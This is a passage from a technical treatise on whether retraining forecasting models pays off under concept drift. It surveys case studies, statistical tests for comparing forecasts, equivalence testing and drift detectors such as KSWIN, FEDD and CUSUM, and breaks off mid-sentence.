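Mielck (2023), in a master's thesis at Aalborg University, added artificial growth to real data to control how much the relation between weather and heat load changed. In Munich, the exact size of that change was unknown. Mielck's data came from a district-heating system with about 4,700 consumers in the Danish town of Ringkøbing. Mielck trained linear regressions on data from 2020 and 2021 and tested them on 2022, forecasting every hour of the coming week.

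Mielck simulated an expanding network by adding smart-meter readings from homes in another Danish city to the 2022 heat load, a few buildings at a time. By the end of the year, the additions amounted to 10%, 20% or 30% of the original mean load, depending on the scenario. In the 30% scenario, the mean over the whole year rose by less than 30%, from 12.1 to 14.0 megawatts (MW), because most of the new buildings were present for only part of the year.

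The frozen model's RMSE was about 1.4 MW with up to 10% growth and rose to about 1.7 MW with 30%. Daily retraining on the latest three months kept the RMSE near 1.4 MW in every scenario, so it lowered the error by about a fifth with 30% growth and made almost no difference with 10% or less. Mielck considers even the larger reduction minor for the operator because it is only about 3% of the mean load.

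Heat demand seems to have fallen in the test year, during the 2022 energy crisis, and without any added buildings the frozen model predicted too much. Growth of 10% roughly cancelled this bias, so the frozen model did well even though the system had changed in both ways.

Including recent heat loads among the inputs also limited the frozen model's error. In the 30% scenario, this reduced its average underprediction by about 0.7 MW, more than a third of the average load added. It helped less for forecasts further ahead, and by the end of the week the frozen model's forecasts were about 0.6 MW too low on average.

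Some retraining schedules did worse than no retraining. One of the worst retrained every six months on only the latest three months of data. A model trained on April to June would have to forecast autumn and early winter with no cold weather in its training data. Mielck's regressions also included temperature raised to the fourth power, and such terms can produce very inaccurate forecasts outside the range of the training data. This probably explains the poor result, though Mielck did not test it. Daily retraining on a three-month window avoids the problem because the training data are always recent.

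Mielck also tried online learning, which adjusts the coefficients slightly after every observation. The online model's RMSE stayed at about 1.75 MW however much the network grew. It was the model least affected by drift, but even at 30% growth it was no more accurate than the frozen model.

### A weather model that changed on a known date

A system can also change because one of the forecaster's inputs comes from another model, and someone improves that model. Weather centres run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, which produces an ensemble of forecasts. The ensemble usually has systematic errors at any particular place, so statisticians correct it with a regression. For temperature, the corrected forecast is often a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ given by

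$$\mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m, \qquad \log \sigma = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 s,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble.

Re-estimating the four coefficients every day on a short rolling window lets them change with the seasons. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), this is still common practice for such regressions, while machine-learning corrections usually train on a long, fixed history.

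Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested whether using a short rolling window is worthwhile. They corrected ensemble temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts at 15 weather stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. On 8 March 2016, the centre changed its model's resolution. This altered the model's terrain heights, which matters most in the mountains.

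The standard scheme in the comparison re-estimated the coefficients daily on the latest 40 days. A second scheme also re-estimated them daily, but added the 81 days around the same date in earlier years to the training data. A third, the "smooth model", was a single regression whose coefficients varied with the day of the year. It was trained on four years of data and not retrained during the test, which lasted up to two years.

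When the weather model did not change, both schemes with several years of data beat the 40-day window at all types of station, with the largest gains in the Alps. Estimation error partly explains this. In a stable system, estimating the two coefficients for the mean from 40 days adds about 5% of the noise variance to the squared error, compared with 0.6% when they are estimated from 320 days. On the 40-day window, the coefficients fluctuated strongly from day to day and followed different paths in successive years.

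In another test, all the initial training data came from before the change in March 2016 and all the test data from after it. After 40 days, the 40-day window contained only new data, while the smooth model was still trained only on old data. The smooth model still did better on the plains and in the foothills. At the Alpine stations, where the change had the most effect, the 40-day window only matched the smooth model, even though the date of the change favoured fast retraining.

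Lang and colleagues conclude that reducing the noise in the coefficients mattered more than adapting quickly. The smooth model could go without retraining because the season was one of its inputs. A regression with neither retraining nor seasonal terms would probably have done much worse, since the ensemble's errors vary over the year. Lang and colleagues found very similar results for daily rainfall with an 80-day window.

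*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) found the same advantage of long histories in a different task, combining temperature forecasts from several sources with learned weights. The error fell as the window for learning the weights grew. Shorter windows made the weights react faster but added noise. Even a 500-day window was too long for the weights to respond to about ten consecutive large errors from a usually good source.

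### Newer data when the physics is stable

The laws that govern the atmosphere do not change, but a model that learns them from data may still benefit from training on recent years. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the global weather from its two most recent states. The training data began in 1979 for every version and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020. They then tested all four on the weather of 2021.

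The oldest version was still competitive with the leading conventional forecast, but the version trained on data up to the end of 2020 was better. Lam and colleagues suggest that newer data help the network capture recent trends, such as the current phase of El Niño or the effects of climate change. In the terms used here, this would be input shift, because the physics stays the same but some atmospheric states become more common. The network has learned most about the states that were common in its training data.

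The newest version also had three more years of data than the oldest, about 8% more, and the extra data could lower the error even if the dates don't matter. A fairer test of recency would drop the three oldest years whenever it added three new ones.

### Short histories

Retraining also helps when the original training set was small, even if the system doesn't change. In *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, Fildes and colleagues (1998) compared several ways of choosing the constants in exponential smoothing, using telecommunications data and the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest. Optimising the constants again at every forecast origin gave more accurate forecasts than optimising them once at the first origin, which was in turn better than using arbitrary values from the literature.

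Re-optimising probably helped because a single short series contains too little information to estimate the constants well, and re-optimising adds newer observations from that series. Fildes and colleagues also found that fixed constants performed well when they were based on a cross-section of many series, which adds observations from other series. Those fixed constants should have done badly if the right constants had been changing substantially over time, so drift seems a less likely explanation.

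The result is consistent with Spiliotis and Petropoulos's finding that partial updates are as good as full ones, because re-optimising the smoothing constants is a partial update.

Electricity-price forecasters often retrain daily for a different reason. Naumzik and Feuerriegel list several earlier studies that re-estimated their models for each trading day, and describe this as an improvement that most others had not used. They expect it to help models adapt to changes in market structure and in the influence of inputs such as wind power. Measuring the gain would require comparing the retrained model with a copy that is not retrained.

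Their four-week window makes frequent retraining hard to avoid, because the season soon changes from the one the model was trained on. Bezold and colleagues used three years of reserve prices and gained almost nothing from retraining. The two studies differ in both market and window length, so a forecaster who finds that a model needs daily retraining should check whether a longer window would remove the need.

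### How these cases differ from the ties

Steady growth especially harms a frozen model because it keeps pushing the errors in the same direction. If the supermarket's mean sales rise by 7 portions a year, the forecasts of a frozen model without recent sales as an input are on average 7 portions too low after one year and 28 too low after four, which is more than the typical daily noise of 20 portions. Sales that drift up and down would usually cause smaller errors over the same period.

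The length of the test matters for the same reason. In Munich, retraining lowered the average error by only 4.4% in the first year, about as much as the differences Zanotti reports for retail sales after a year. If Spoek and colleagues had stopped at the end of 2021, they too might have found little difference between retraining and not retraining. *Fine-scale spatiotemporal air pollution analysis using mobile monitors on Google Street View* (2018) reports that a model fitted once to the first 21 weeks of data predicted nitrogen dioxide about as well as models refitted on a sliding window. It interprets this as a sign of stability but notes that the stability may not hold over a longer period.

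The initial history was also much shorter in Munich than in the retail studies. The frozen models were trained on one year of hourly data from a single network, fewer than 9,000 observations, compared with more than 20 million for the Walmart models. Retraining did not add observations, because the window stayed at twelve months. But a year contains only one winter, so a model can easily be fitted to peculiarities of that winter that won't recur. This risk is somewhat lower with the supermarket's two years of ice cream sales, though they still contain only two summers.

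The type of model may matter as much as the system. In Munich, direct XGBoost gained the most from retraining because its frozen copy had such a high error. Retraining XGBoost 149 times lowered that error by 36%, while replacing it with a TFT model that was never retrained would have lowered it by 44%.

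## What near-identical errors show about whether the system changed

When a frozen and a retrained model score almost the same, it is natural to conclude that the system did not change. Zanotti, for example, attributes the near-equal errors on retail sales to stable demand. The argument behind this conclusion has four premises:

1. A change in the system would have made the frozen model's forecasts worse.
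2. Retraining would have repaired the damage.
3. The error measure would have shown the difference.
4. The test found no difference.

If all four are true, nothing relevant changed. But any of them can be false, and then the supermarket's two copies can have near-identical errors even though the ice cream market has changed.

### Changes that do not hurt the frozen model

A frozen model can adjust to a change through its inputs, as the model that used a seven-day mean did after the campsite opened. Over six months, its score would be almost the same as a retrained copy's.

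A change also doesn't make forecasts worse until the conditions it affects occur. If customers stopped responding to price cuts in February and the supermarket's next price cut is in August, a test that ends in June can't detect the change.

Changes in several parameters can also offset each other. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, give an example with two simplified models of an economy whose behaviour depends on three numbers, $A$, $C$ and $D$. Neither model is correct, and which one fits better depends only on $A - C/D$. If $A$ and $C/D$ both rise by 0.2, the economy changes but the result of the comparison stays the same. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes more generally that a model's forecasting performance can change without a break in its parameters, and can stay the same despite one.

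### Damage that retraining does not repair

A long window may contain too little new data for retraining to change the forecast much. Suppose both copies forecast with a plain average of 731 days, and mean sales fall permanently by 10 portions. Thirty days later, the retrained copy's forecast has dropped by only 0.4 portions. With daily noise of 20 portions, the expected RMSE is now 22.4 for the frozen copy and 22.2 for the retrained one. Both errors have risen by more than 10%, but they differ by less than 1%.

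Comparing two retraining intervals can also miss a change in the system, for a similar reason. In the slow-drift example, the errors from daily and monthly retraining differed by only 0.04 portions, even though the mean was changing the whole time.

Sometimes new data can't help because the model lacks the necessary input. Suppose a concert hall opens next to the supermarket. Sales rise by 30 portions on concert days and fall by 30 on an equal number of other days, when customers avoid a nearby building site. Neither copy has the concert programme as an input, and average sales are unchanged, so retraining has nothing to correct. The RMSE of both copies rises from 20 to 36 portions. Adding the programme as an input would remove most of the added error, but it would also change the model's form.

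Forecasters who work independently can share errors too. Rossi compares the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts with those from a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low between 1970 and 1980, then too high for two decades. The difference between their errors could not have revealed a mistake they shared. Analysts should therefore plot each copy's error over time as well as the gap between them.

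### Changes that the error measure misses

Suppose sales still average 250 portions but become more erratic, with the standard deviation of the noise rising from 20 to 30. The best point forecast is still 250. Both copies' RMSE rises to 30, and the expected difference between their losses is zero.

To cover demand on 90% of days, the frozen copy recommends that the supermarket stock 26 portions more than the average, based on the old spread. After the change, this covers demand on only 80% of days, so ice cream runs out twice as often as planned. A copy that re-estimates the spread would recommend 38 portions more than the average. The two copies have identical squared errors, but the frozen copy's expected quantile loss is about 11% higher.

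### Gains and losses that cancel

The average over a whole test can hide a period in which retraining helped and another in which it did harm. Suppose both copies forecast with a 90-day average, and roadworks lower sales by 20 portions a day for 30 days. The retrained copy gradually adjusts. After the road reopens, its window still contains the roadworks, so its forecasts are too low for another 90 days. Ignoring estimation noise, the mean squared errors are:

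| Period | Frozen | Retrained | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of roadworks | 800 | 681 | 119 |
| Next 90 days | 400 | 435 | −35 |
| All 120 days | 500 | 496 | 4 |

The overall difference is less than 1%, although the system changed twice and the two copies performed quite differently each time.

Gains and losses can also cancel across series. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz et al., 2026) compared Chronos-2 with a Transformer neural network trained on the electricity use of 287 customers. Chronos-2 had the lower average error, but it was significantly better for only 14% of the customers, while the Transformer was significantly better for 39%. Chronos-2 did especially well on the customers who were hardest to forecast, whose large errors weigh heavily in the average.

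A supermarket chain could make the same mistake with retraining. If retraining lowers the error by 10% for one product in twenty and does nothing for the others, the average error falls by only 0.5%. Testing each product separately would reveal more, but some differences would look significant by chance. With 287 pairs of equally accurate forecasts and a one-sided 5% test in each direction, about 14 tests would wrongly favour each model.

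### What a tie can rule out

A tie supports the narrower conclusion that the system did not change during the test in any way that would have let retraining this model on this window lower this error measure by more than the test could detect.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, work out when a broader conclusion would follow. Under one of their definitions, which closely matches a retraining test, drift occurs when a model trained on data from a later window performs better in that window than a model trained on data from an earlier one. They prove that this happens exactly when no single model is close to the best in both windows, provided that the training method approaches the best possible model as the data grow and the loss singles out one best model.

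A further theorem links this to real drift, for yes-or-no outcomes scored with squared error. If the type of model can approximate any continuous function, real drift occurs exactly when, for some pair of periods, no single model is close to the best in both. A tie is therefore better evidence of a stable relation when the model is flexible and has plenty of data from before and after the suspected change.

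For a less flexible model, even a clear gap in error between the old and retrained versions does not prove that the relation changed. Suppose ice cream sales rise slowly with temperature on cool days and steeply on hot ones. A straight line fitted in winter is too flat for summer, so a line refitted in summer will predict better, even though the curve is the same all year. Hinder and colleagues prove that input shift can make a new model necessary for linear regression. Input shift cannot make one necessary for decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which can fit any shape given enough data.

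The conclusion also depends on the window length. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, show that a test at a single window size may miss a real difference. But if analysts try many sizes and report only the largest difference, they are likely to find one by chance. Rossi and Inoue therefore propose tests that consider a wide range of sizes together.

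### Why one model's error can mislead

Some monitoring systems have no retrained copy for comparison and watch only the error of the model in use. Hinder and colleagues show that a change in this error is a reliable sign that the model needs retraining only if the best achievable error stays constant. If the best achievable error changes, the system can raise false alarms or miss real changes:

| Situation | Noise variance | Frozen model's squared bias | Frozen model's MSE | Best achievable MSE |
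|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| More noise, same relation | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Less noise, changed relation | 300 | 100 | 400 | 300 |

When only the noise increases, the error rises by a quarter although retraining would not help. When the relation changes but the noise decreases, the error stays at 400 although a new model could reach 300. Similarly, in Munich, an easier year hid much of the frozen models' ageing. If a retrained copy has had enough data to recover, comparing its loss with the frozen model's avoids this confusion, because both face the same noise.

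Hinder and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled the inputs and the relation separately, using eight artificial and three real datasets, eight types of classifier and 1,000 repetitions. Input shift alone significantly reduced accuracy for almost every classifier and dataset, so a rise in error does not show that the relation changed.

They then trained the classifiers on a mixture of data from before and after a change, which is what a rolling window contains for a while after the change. After real drift, the mixture did better than unmixed data but worse than if there had been no drift. After input shift, it mostly did about as well as data without drift. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods gained most from the additional data, and the linear classifiers gained nothing.

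### Testing the average loss difference

Even if all the changes described so far would have produced a gap, the test may have been too short to find it. The usual method is the Diebold-Mariano test, which two economists proposed in 1995. It takes the loss difference $d_t$ for each day, averages it over $n$ days, and divides the average by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt n}, \qquad \omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j \geq 1}\gamma_j.$$

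Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily loss difference and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between loss differences $j$ days apart. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The test uses the differences between the two models' errors because both models forecast the same days. For yoghurt, one of the supermarket's steadier products, both copies have a mean absolute error of about 10 pots a day. The daily absolute error might have a standard deviation of 7.5 pots, mostly because some days are harder to forecast than others. But the two copies make nearly the same forecast, so the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of only 0.6 pots. Over 365 days, the standard error of the average difference is 0.03 pots. If the analysts had tested each copy on a different year, the standard error would have been about 0.56 pots.

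The covariances matter because the differences on neighbouring days tend to be similar. For example, if the frozen copy underestimates sales in hot weather, it will do badly on several days in a row. Suppose each day's difference has a correlation of about 0.38 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps. The true standard error is then 1.5 times the simple one, and a year of data contains as much information as 162 independent days.

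Estimating the covariances can be difficult. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimate of $\omega^2$ is often negative when forecasts are made several steps ahead and the test period is short. The analyst then can't compute a standard error without switching to an estimator that guarantees a positive value.

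The block bootstrap is an alternative that avoids adding up covariances. It creates many artificial test periods by drawing blocks of consecutive days from the real one, with replacement, and recalculates the average loss difference for each. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval. For their main comparison of models, Spoek and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of seven-day blocks and used the same blocks for every model, so the comparison stayed paired. Seven-day blocks preserve the similarity between neighbouring days but lose most of the dependence over longer periods, so the interval would be too narrow if one copy did better for months at a time.

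### Testing a training schedule

The frozen and retrained copies may differ only in when they were trained. Older tests were designed to compare models at their true parameters, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. In a stable system, both copies have the same true parameters, so they do not differ by that standard.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) compares forecasts made with the parameters as actually estimated. An earlier version of the paper (Giacomini and White, 2003) explains that a good model can forecast badly if its parameters are imprecise or out of date. The tests therefore evaluate the whole forecasting method, including the estimation procedure and the training window. The theory requires a window of limited length, which excludes expanding windows.

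Giacomini and White also ask whether anything known in advance predicts which method will do better. Suppose retraining lowers the supermarket's squared error by 5 on hot days and raises it by 5 on an equal number of cool days. The average difference is zero, but multiplying each day's difference by an indicator for hot weather reveals the pattern. The test can detect only patterns related to the variables the analyst chose. Giacomini and White warn that if these are poorly chosen, the test can fail to reject the hypothesis of equality even though that hypothesis is false.

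*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis they test can't be true, because two methods re-estimated on rolling windows cannot have exactly equal expected accuracy given everything known at the time.

A more practical problem for retraining comparisons is that the test of average accuracy is invalid for a model estimated only once, as *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (McCracken, 2019) shows. In the simplest version of the example, outcomes vary around a small positive mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. One method always forecasts zero, and the other forecasts the average of $R$ past observations. If $\mu = s/\sqrt{R}$, the squared bias of the zero forecast equals the variance of the average, so the two methods are equally accurate over many possible training sets.

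But a frozen average comes from just one training set. It is either closer to $\mu$ than zero is or further away, and it stays fixed for the whole test period, so with enough test data the test will always show a significant difference. In McCracken's simulations, the rate of false rejections was far above the intended 5% and generally rose as the test period became longer. McCracken later published the counterexample in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020).

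The supermarket's frozen copy was also estimated only once, and as calculated earlier, luck in the training data can make it about 1% better or worse in a stable system. A significant difference in a long test may therefore reflect only that luck. A lucky frozen copy can also tie with the retrained one after a real change, because its good estimates offset the accuracy lost to the change. The Diebold-Mariano test can still compare this copy with retraining, but conclusions about frozen models in general require several copies trained on different periods.

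Retraining on a rolling window causes a milder problem. Consecutive windows share most of their data, so the loss differences can be correlated for almost as long as the window. With a 731-day window, loss differences up to 730 days apart can be correlated, but McCracken's rule for choosing the number of lags would include only about six for a year of daily data. Even so, in the simulations with rolling windows and forecasts one step ahead, the false rejection rate was between 3% and 9%. At longer horizons, it reached 20% in small samples. The larger difficulty was detecting real differences, which the test did less than 20% of the time in most cases, except with the longest test sample of 1,000 observations.

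### Following the difference over time

A fluctuation test looks for reversals like the one after the roadworks. In Giacomini and Rossi's version, the analyst averages the loss difference over a moving window of $m$ days and standardises it:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2+1}^{t+m/2} d_j.$$

A plot of $F_t$ over time shows which copy was doing better in each part of the test period. The test rejects equal performance if the line crosses a boundary that depends on the ratio of $m$ to the length of the test period. The boundary has to be wider than ±1.96 because the line could cross it by chance at many points.

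Giacomini and Rossi give a simulated example in which one model is better early on and the other is better later. The two seem about equally good over the whole sample, but the fluctuation test rejects equality. In the roadworks example with 30-day averages, the expected loss difference would be 119 at the end of the roadworks and −44 a month later.

A small $m$ can reveal brief changes but produces noisy averages, while a large $m$ may combine a gain with the loss that follows it. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a test for a single change in relative performance, which estimates when the change occurred. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) instead suggests applying standard tests for structural breaks to the average loss difference.

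### From no significant difference to near-equality

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with a difference of zero. They may also be compatible with a large difference. Suppose the frozen yoghurt model's error is 0.02 pots higher than the retrained model's, on an average error of 10. The standard deviation and autocorrelation are the same as before:

| Length of test | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | True difference needed for an 80% chance of significance |
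|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.164 | −0.25 to 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 365 days | 0.047 | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 730 days | 0.033 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.09 |

None of these results is significant. But after 30 days, the frozen model might be anywhere from 2.9% worse to 2.5% better, so the test can't show whether it is better or worse. If the frozen model were 2% worse, a 30-day test would find a significant difference only about 23% of the time. A year-long test would find one about 99% of the time.

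An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin and looking for evidence against this. The analysts choose the margin before the test, for example from the cost of retraining. Suppose they decide that a difference of less than 1%, or 0.1 pots, is too small to matter. They run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the frozen model is at least 0.1 pots worse and the other to rule out that it is at least 0.1 pots better.

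The result passes both tests exactly when the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Over 365 days, the upper end is 0.098 before rounding, so the result barely passes. The same data would have failed with a margin of 0.9%, so the analysts must choose the margin before seeing the result. If they want to know only whether it is safe to stop retraining, the upper end alone matters.

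Equivalence tests need a lot of data. With a 1% margin, the yoghurt comparison cannot pass with fewer than 220 days of data, even if the observed difference is zero, because the interval is too wide. If the true difference is zero, a one-year test passes only 37% of the time and a two-year test 83%.

Forecast errors can be equivalent within 1% even if the system has changed, because a change can be large compared with its effect on the error. In the ice cream example, a permanent shift of 2 portions a day adds only 4 to the fixed copy's mean squared error of 400, so the two copies' errors differ by only 1% even if the retrained copy recovers immediately.

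### How far a tie should change the odds

How strongly a tie supports stability depends on how often the same test would produce a tie after a change. Suppose it does so 95% of the time in a stable system and 60% of the time in one that has changed. If the analysts initially thought both equally likely, the probability of no change after seeing a tie is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5} = 0.61.$$

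The tie in errors raises the probability that the system has not changed from 50% to only 61%. If a more sensitive test would produce a tie after a change only 10% of the time, a tie on that test would instead raise the probability to 90%.

The analysts' initial estimate also matters. Suppose a rival has just opened across the street, and they think there is only a 20% chance that the market is unchanged. A tie raises that probability to 28% with the weak test and 70% with the sensitive one.

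Three independent ties with the weak test would raise the probability that the system is stable from 50% to 80%, but repeated tests of the same model are rarely independent. If the model's inputs account for a change in the system in the first test, they will probably do so in the next two.

These calculations require a definition of "changed". Near-identical errors are almost as likely after a tiny change as after no change, so they are almost no evidence against a tiny change. The analysts should therefore decide how large a change would matter and estimate how often their test would miss it.

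### Checks that make a tie more informative

Analysts can estimate this by inserting artificial drift of a known size. They might alter the ice cream sales from March onwards as if each extra degree had added one fewer portion than before, then run both copies again. If daily temperatures differ from their average by about 5 degrees, the change adds 25 to the frozen copy's mean squared error, or 6% of the noise variance. Halving the change would add a quarter as much. They could repeat this with different starting dates and sizes. If the copies still tie in 60 out of 100 runs with a change large enough to matter, the test is as weak as the first one in the previous section.

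In Mielck's experiment with added buildings, 10% growth produced almost no gap in error, so near-identical errors in that set-up would be little evidence for or against growth of that size.

Shuffling the data can also show what the comparison looks like without drift. Hinder and colleagues shuffled their real datasets to remove any existing drift before inserting their own. The supermarket could shuffle whole weeks, keeping each day's sales with that day's inputs, and run both copies on many shuffled versions. If the loss difference in the real data lies well outside the range found in the shuffled data, the order of the weeks matters, which suggests that something changed.

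Another check is to train models on several periods and test each of them on several later ones. Suppose mean sales rise by 5 portions a year and the model has no input that reflects this. The noise has a standard deviation of 20 portions in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The expected RMSEs are:

| Trained on | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25.0 | 26.9 | 32.6 |
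| 2021 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 29.0 |
| 2022 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 |
| 2023 | – | 18.7 | 23.3 |
| 2024 | – | – | 21.6 |

The 2024 column suggests that the model trained on 2022 has aged, even though its error is the same in 2023 and 2024. A model trained a year later would have had an error of 18.7 in 2024 instead of 20.6. All the models in a column are tested on the same days, so differences in their errors must come from their training data. In a stable system, the errors in each column would be about equal. Spoek and colleagues tested models trained on 2020 and on 2023 on the data for 2024, which gives two entries in one such column.

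Filling in the empty cells can be informative too. A model trained on 2024 data can't forecast 2023 in practice, but its errors on 2023 data help show whether the relation was the same in both years.

In the same table, error rises with model age. Averaged over the three test years, it is 20.3 for models trained on data from one year before the test year, 22.1 for two years before and 24.7 for three years before. Each average covers the same test years, so an unusually easy or difficult year affects all of them. A steady rise with age is evidence of continuing drift, while a higher error for only one training year suggests that that year was unusual.

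The frozen model's average signed error measures whether its forecasts are too high or too low overall, and it can reveal a change in level sooner than the loss difference can. Suppose ice cream sales shift by $\delta$ portions and the retrained copy recovers at once. The difference in squared error has a mean of $\delta^2$ and a standard deviation of $2\delta s$, so after $n$ independent days its average is $\delta\sqrt n/(2s)$ standard errors from zero. The average signed error is $\delta\sqrt n/s$ standard errors from zero, twice as many. For a shift of 4 portions over 181 days, the two averages are 1.3 and 2.7 standard errors from zero, so only the signed errors would probably reveal the shift. They would not reveal changes that raise sales on some days and lower them equally on others.

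Comparisons of neural networks also need several random seeds, because the Diebold-Mariano test and the block bootstrap account for chance in the test days but not in the training run. Suppose the seed alone changes a network's overall error with a standard deviation of 1%. With a single frozen network, a 90% interval that includes seed variation extends at least 1.6% either side of the observed difference, so the comparison can't pass an equivalence test with a 1% margin, however long it lasts. Averaging the errors of ten frozen networks with different seeds reduces the seed's contribution from 1.6% to about 0.5%.

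## How tests for breaks and drift detectors work

Comparing a frozen model with a retrained one reveals a change only if their errors differ. Break tests and drift detectors look for change more directly. Econometricians designed break tests to examine a model's parameters over a finished sample. Drift detectors come mainly from research on data streams, and most check each new observation as it arrives. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that data-stream research addresses whether a change occurred but not what to do about it.

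| Method | Input | Statistic | Signals when | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow test | Data before and after a known date | Improvement in fit from two separate regressions | Above a critical value | Break or no break at that date |
| Sup-Wald test | A whole sample | Largest improvement over all possible dates | Above a higher critical value | Break or no break, and an estimated date |
| KSWIN | Recent and older values | Largest gap between their cumulative distributions | Above a threshold set by the sample size | Alarm |
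| FEDD | A recent and a reference window | Distance between features of the two windows | Unusually large | Alarm |
| CUSUM, Page-Hinkley | Errors | Accumulated excess over the normal error | Above a chosen threshold | Alarm |
| DDM | Errors sorted into small and large | Share of large errors so far | Well above its lowest value | Alarm |
| ADWIN | Errors | Difference in mean between older and newer errors | Too large at any split | Alarm and a shorter window |
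| Forecast-breakdown test | Training and test errors | Average test loss minus average training loss | More than 1.645 standard errors | Breakdown or none |
| Conformal test martingale | Ranks of the errors | Winnings from bets against stability | Above, for example, 100 | Alarm |

### Tests for a change in the parameters

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960, checks for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one regression to the whole sample, then separate regressions to the data before and after the date. With $k$ parameters and $n$ observations, the statistic is

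$$F = \frac{(R - R_1 - R_2)/k}{(R_1 + R_2)/(n-2k)},$$

where $R$ is the sum of squared errors from the single regression, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums from the separate ones.

Suppose the supermarket's analysts relate ice cream sales to temperature over 200 days, 100 of them after the rival opened. The single regression has $R = 82{,}000$, and the $R$ values of the separate regressions add up to 78,400. With two parameters, $F = 1{,}800/400 = 4.5$. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.04, so the test indicates a break. The test assumes that the noise is equally strong in both periods, so its result can be misleading if the noise also changed.

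If the analysts don't know the date, they could try every date and report the largest statistic, but a search over many dates will often find an apparent break by chance. Donald Andrews worked out the correct critical values for the largest statistic in 1993. The sup-Wald test computes a Wald statistic, which here equals $kF$, for every date except those near the ends of the sample, usually the first and last 15%. With two parameters, the largest value has to exceed about 11.7, compared with 6.0 for a single known date. If the largest value came at the date of the rival's opening, it would be $2 \times 4.5 = 9.0$, so the analysts would find a break if they knew the date beforehand but not if they had to search for it.

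Because the test excludes both ends of the window, it cannot place a break in the latest 110 days of a 731-day window, the period that matters most to an analyst deciding whether to retrain. A significant result also shows only that the parameters changed. Boot and Pick's stricter version tests whether the change is large enough to affect forecasts.

### Comparing recent data with older data

KSWIN, short for Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing, compares the latest $r$ values with $r$ values drawn at random from the older part of a window. For every level $x$, it calculates the share of each sample at or below $x$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, and the alarm threshold is

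$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln \alpha}{r}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, applied it to daily forecast errors with $r = 30$, a window of 100 days and $\alpha = 0.005$. The threshold is then 0.42. If 20 of the latest 30 errors exceed 25 portions but only 7 of the 30 older ones do, the gap is 13/30, or 0.43, and KSWIN raises an alarm.

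KSWIN compares whole distributions, so it can detect a change in spread even when the mean stays the same. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang et al., 2025) gives this as its advantage over methods that track only the mean. However, KSWIN ignores the order of the values. If hot days used to come in runs and now alternate with cold days, the two samples it compares can look identical.

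FEDD (feature extraction drift detection) does use the order of the values. As Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues describe it, FEDD summarises each window by eight features. Six are linear: autocorrelation, partial autocorrelation, variance, skewness, kurtosis and the turning-point rate, which is the share of values that are higher or lower than both neighbours. The other two, bicorrelation and mutual information, capture non-linear dependence between values at different times. FEDD then measures the distance between the features of the current window and those of a reference window. The original version raises an alarm when a smoothed average of this distance rises unusually far.

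FEDD's eight features don't include the mean, so it has only a limited time to detect a pure change in level. If ice cream sales rise permanently by 20 portions, the variance increases while the window contains both levels, but all eight features return to their old values once the window contains only days after the rise. This may not matter if the forecasting model adjusts to the new level through its inputs, but it does otherwise. In *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift*, Poenaru-Olaru (2026) tried FEDD on a capacity-forecasting system at the bank ING and concluded that detectors for time series still need more research.

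### Monitoring the forecast errors

The oldest of the error-based methods is CUSUM, the cumulative sum, which Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. It adds up how far each value $x_t$ lies above a reference level $\mu^*$ and starts again whenever the total falls below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - \mu^*).$$

The detector signals a change when the sum $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. The reference value lies between the normal mean and the mean after the change that the analyst wants to detect, so the sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it.

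How quickly this works depends on the size of the change. Suppose the analysts watch the frozen model's signed errors, which have a standard deviation of 20 portions, and accept one false alarm every 1,000 days on average. If they put the reference halfway to the shift they expect, the standard approximation for independent normal errors gives:

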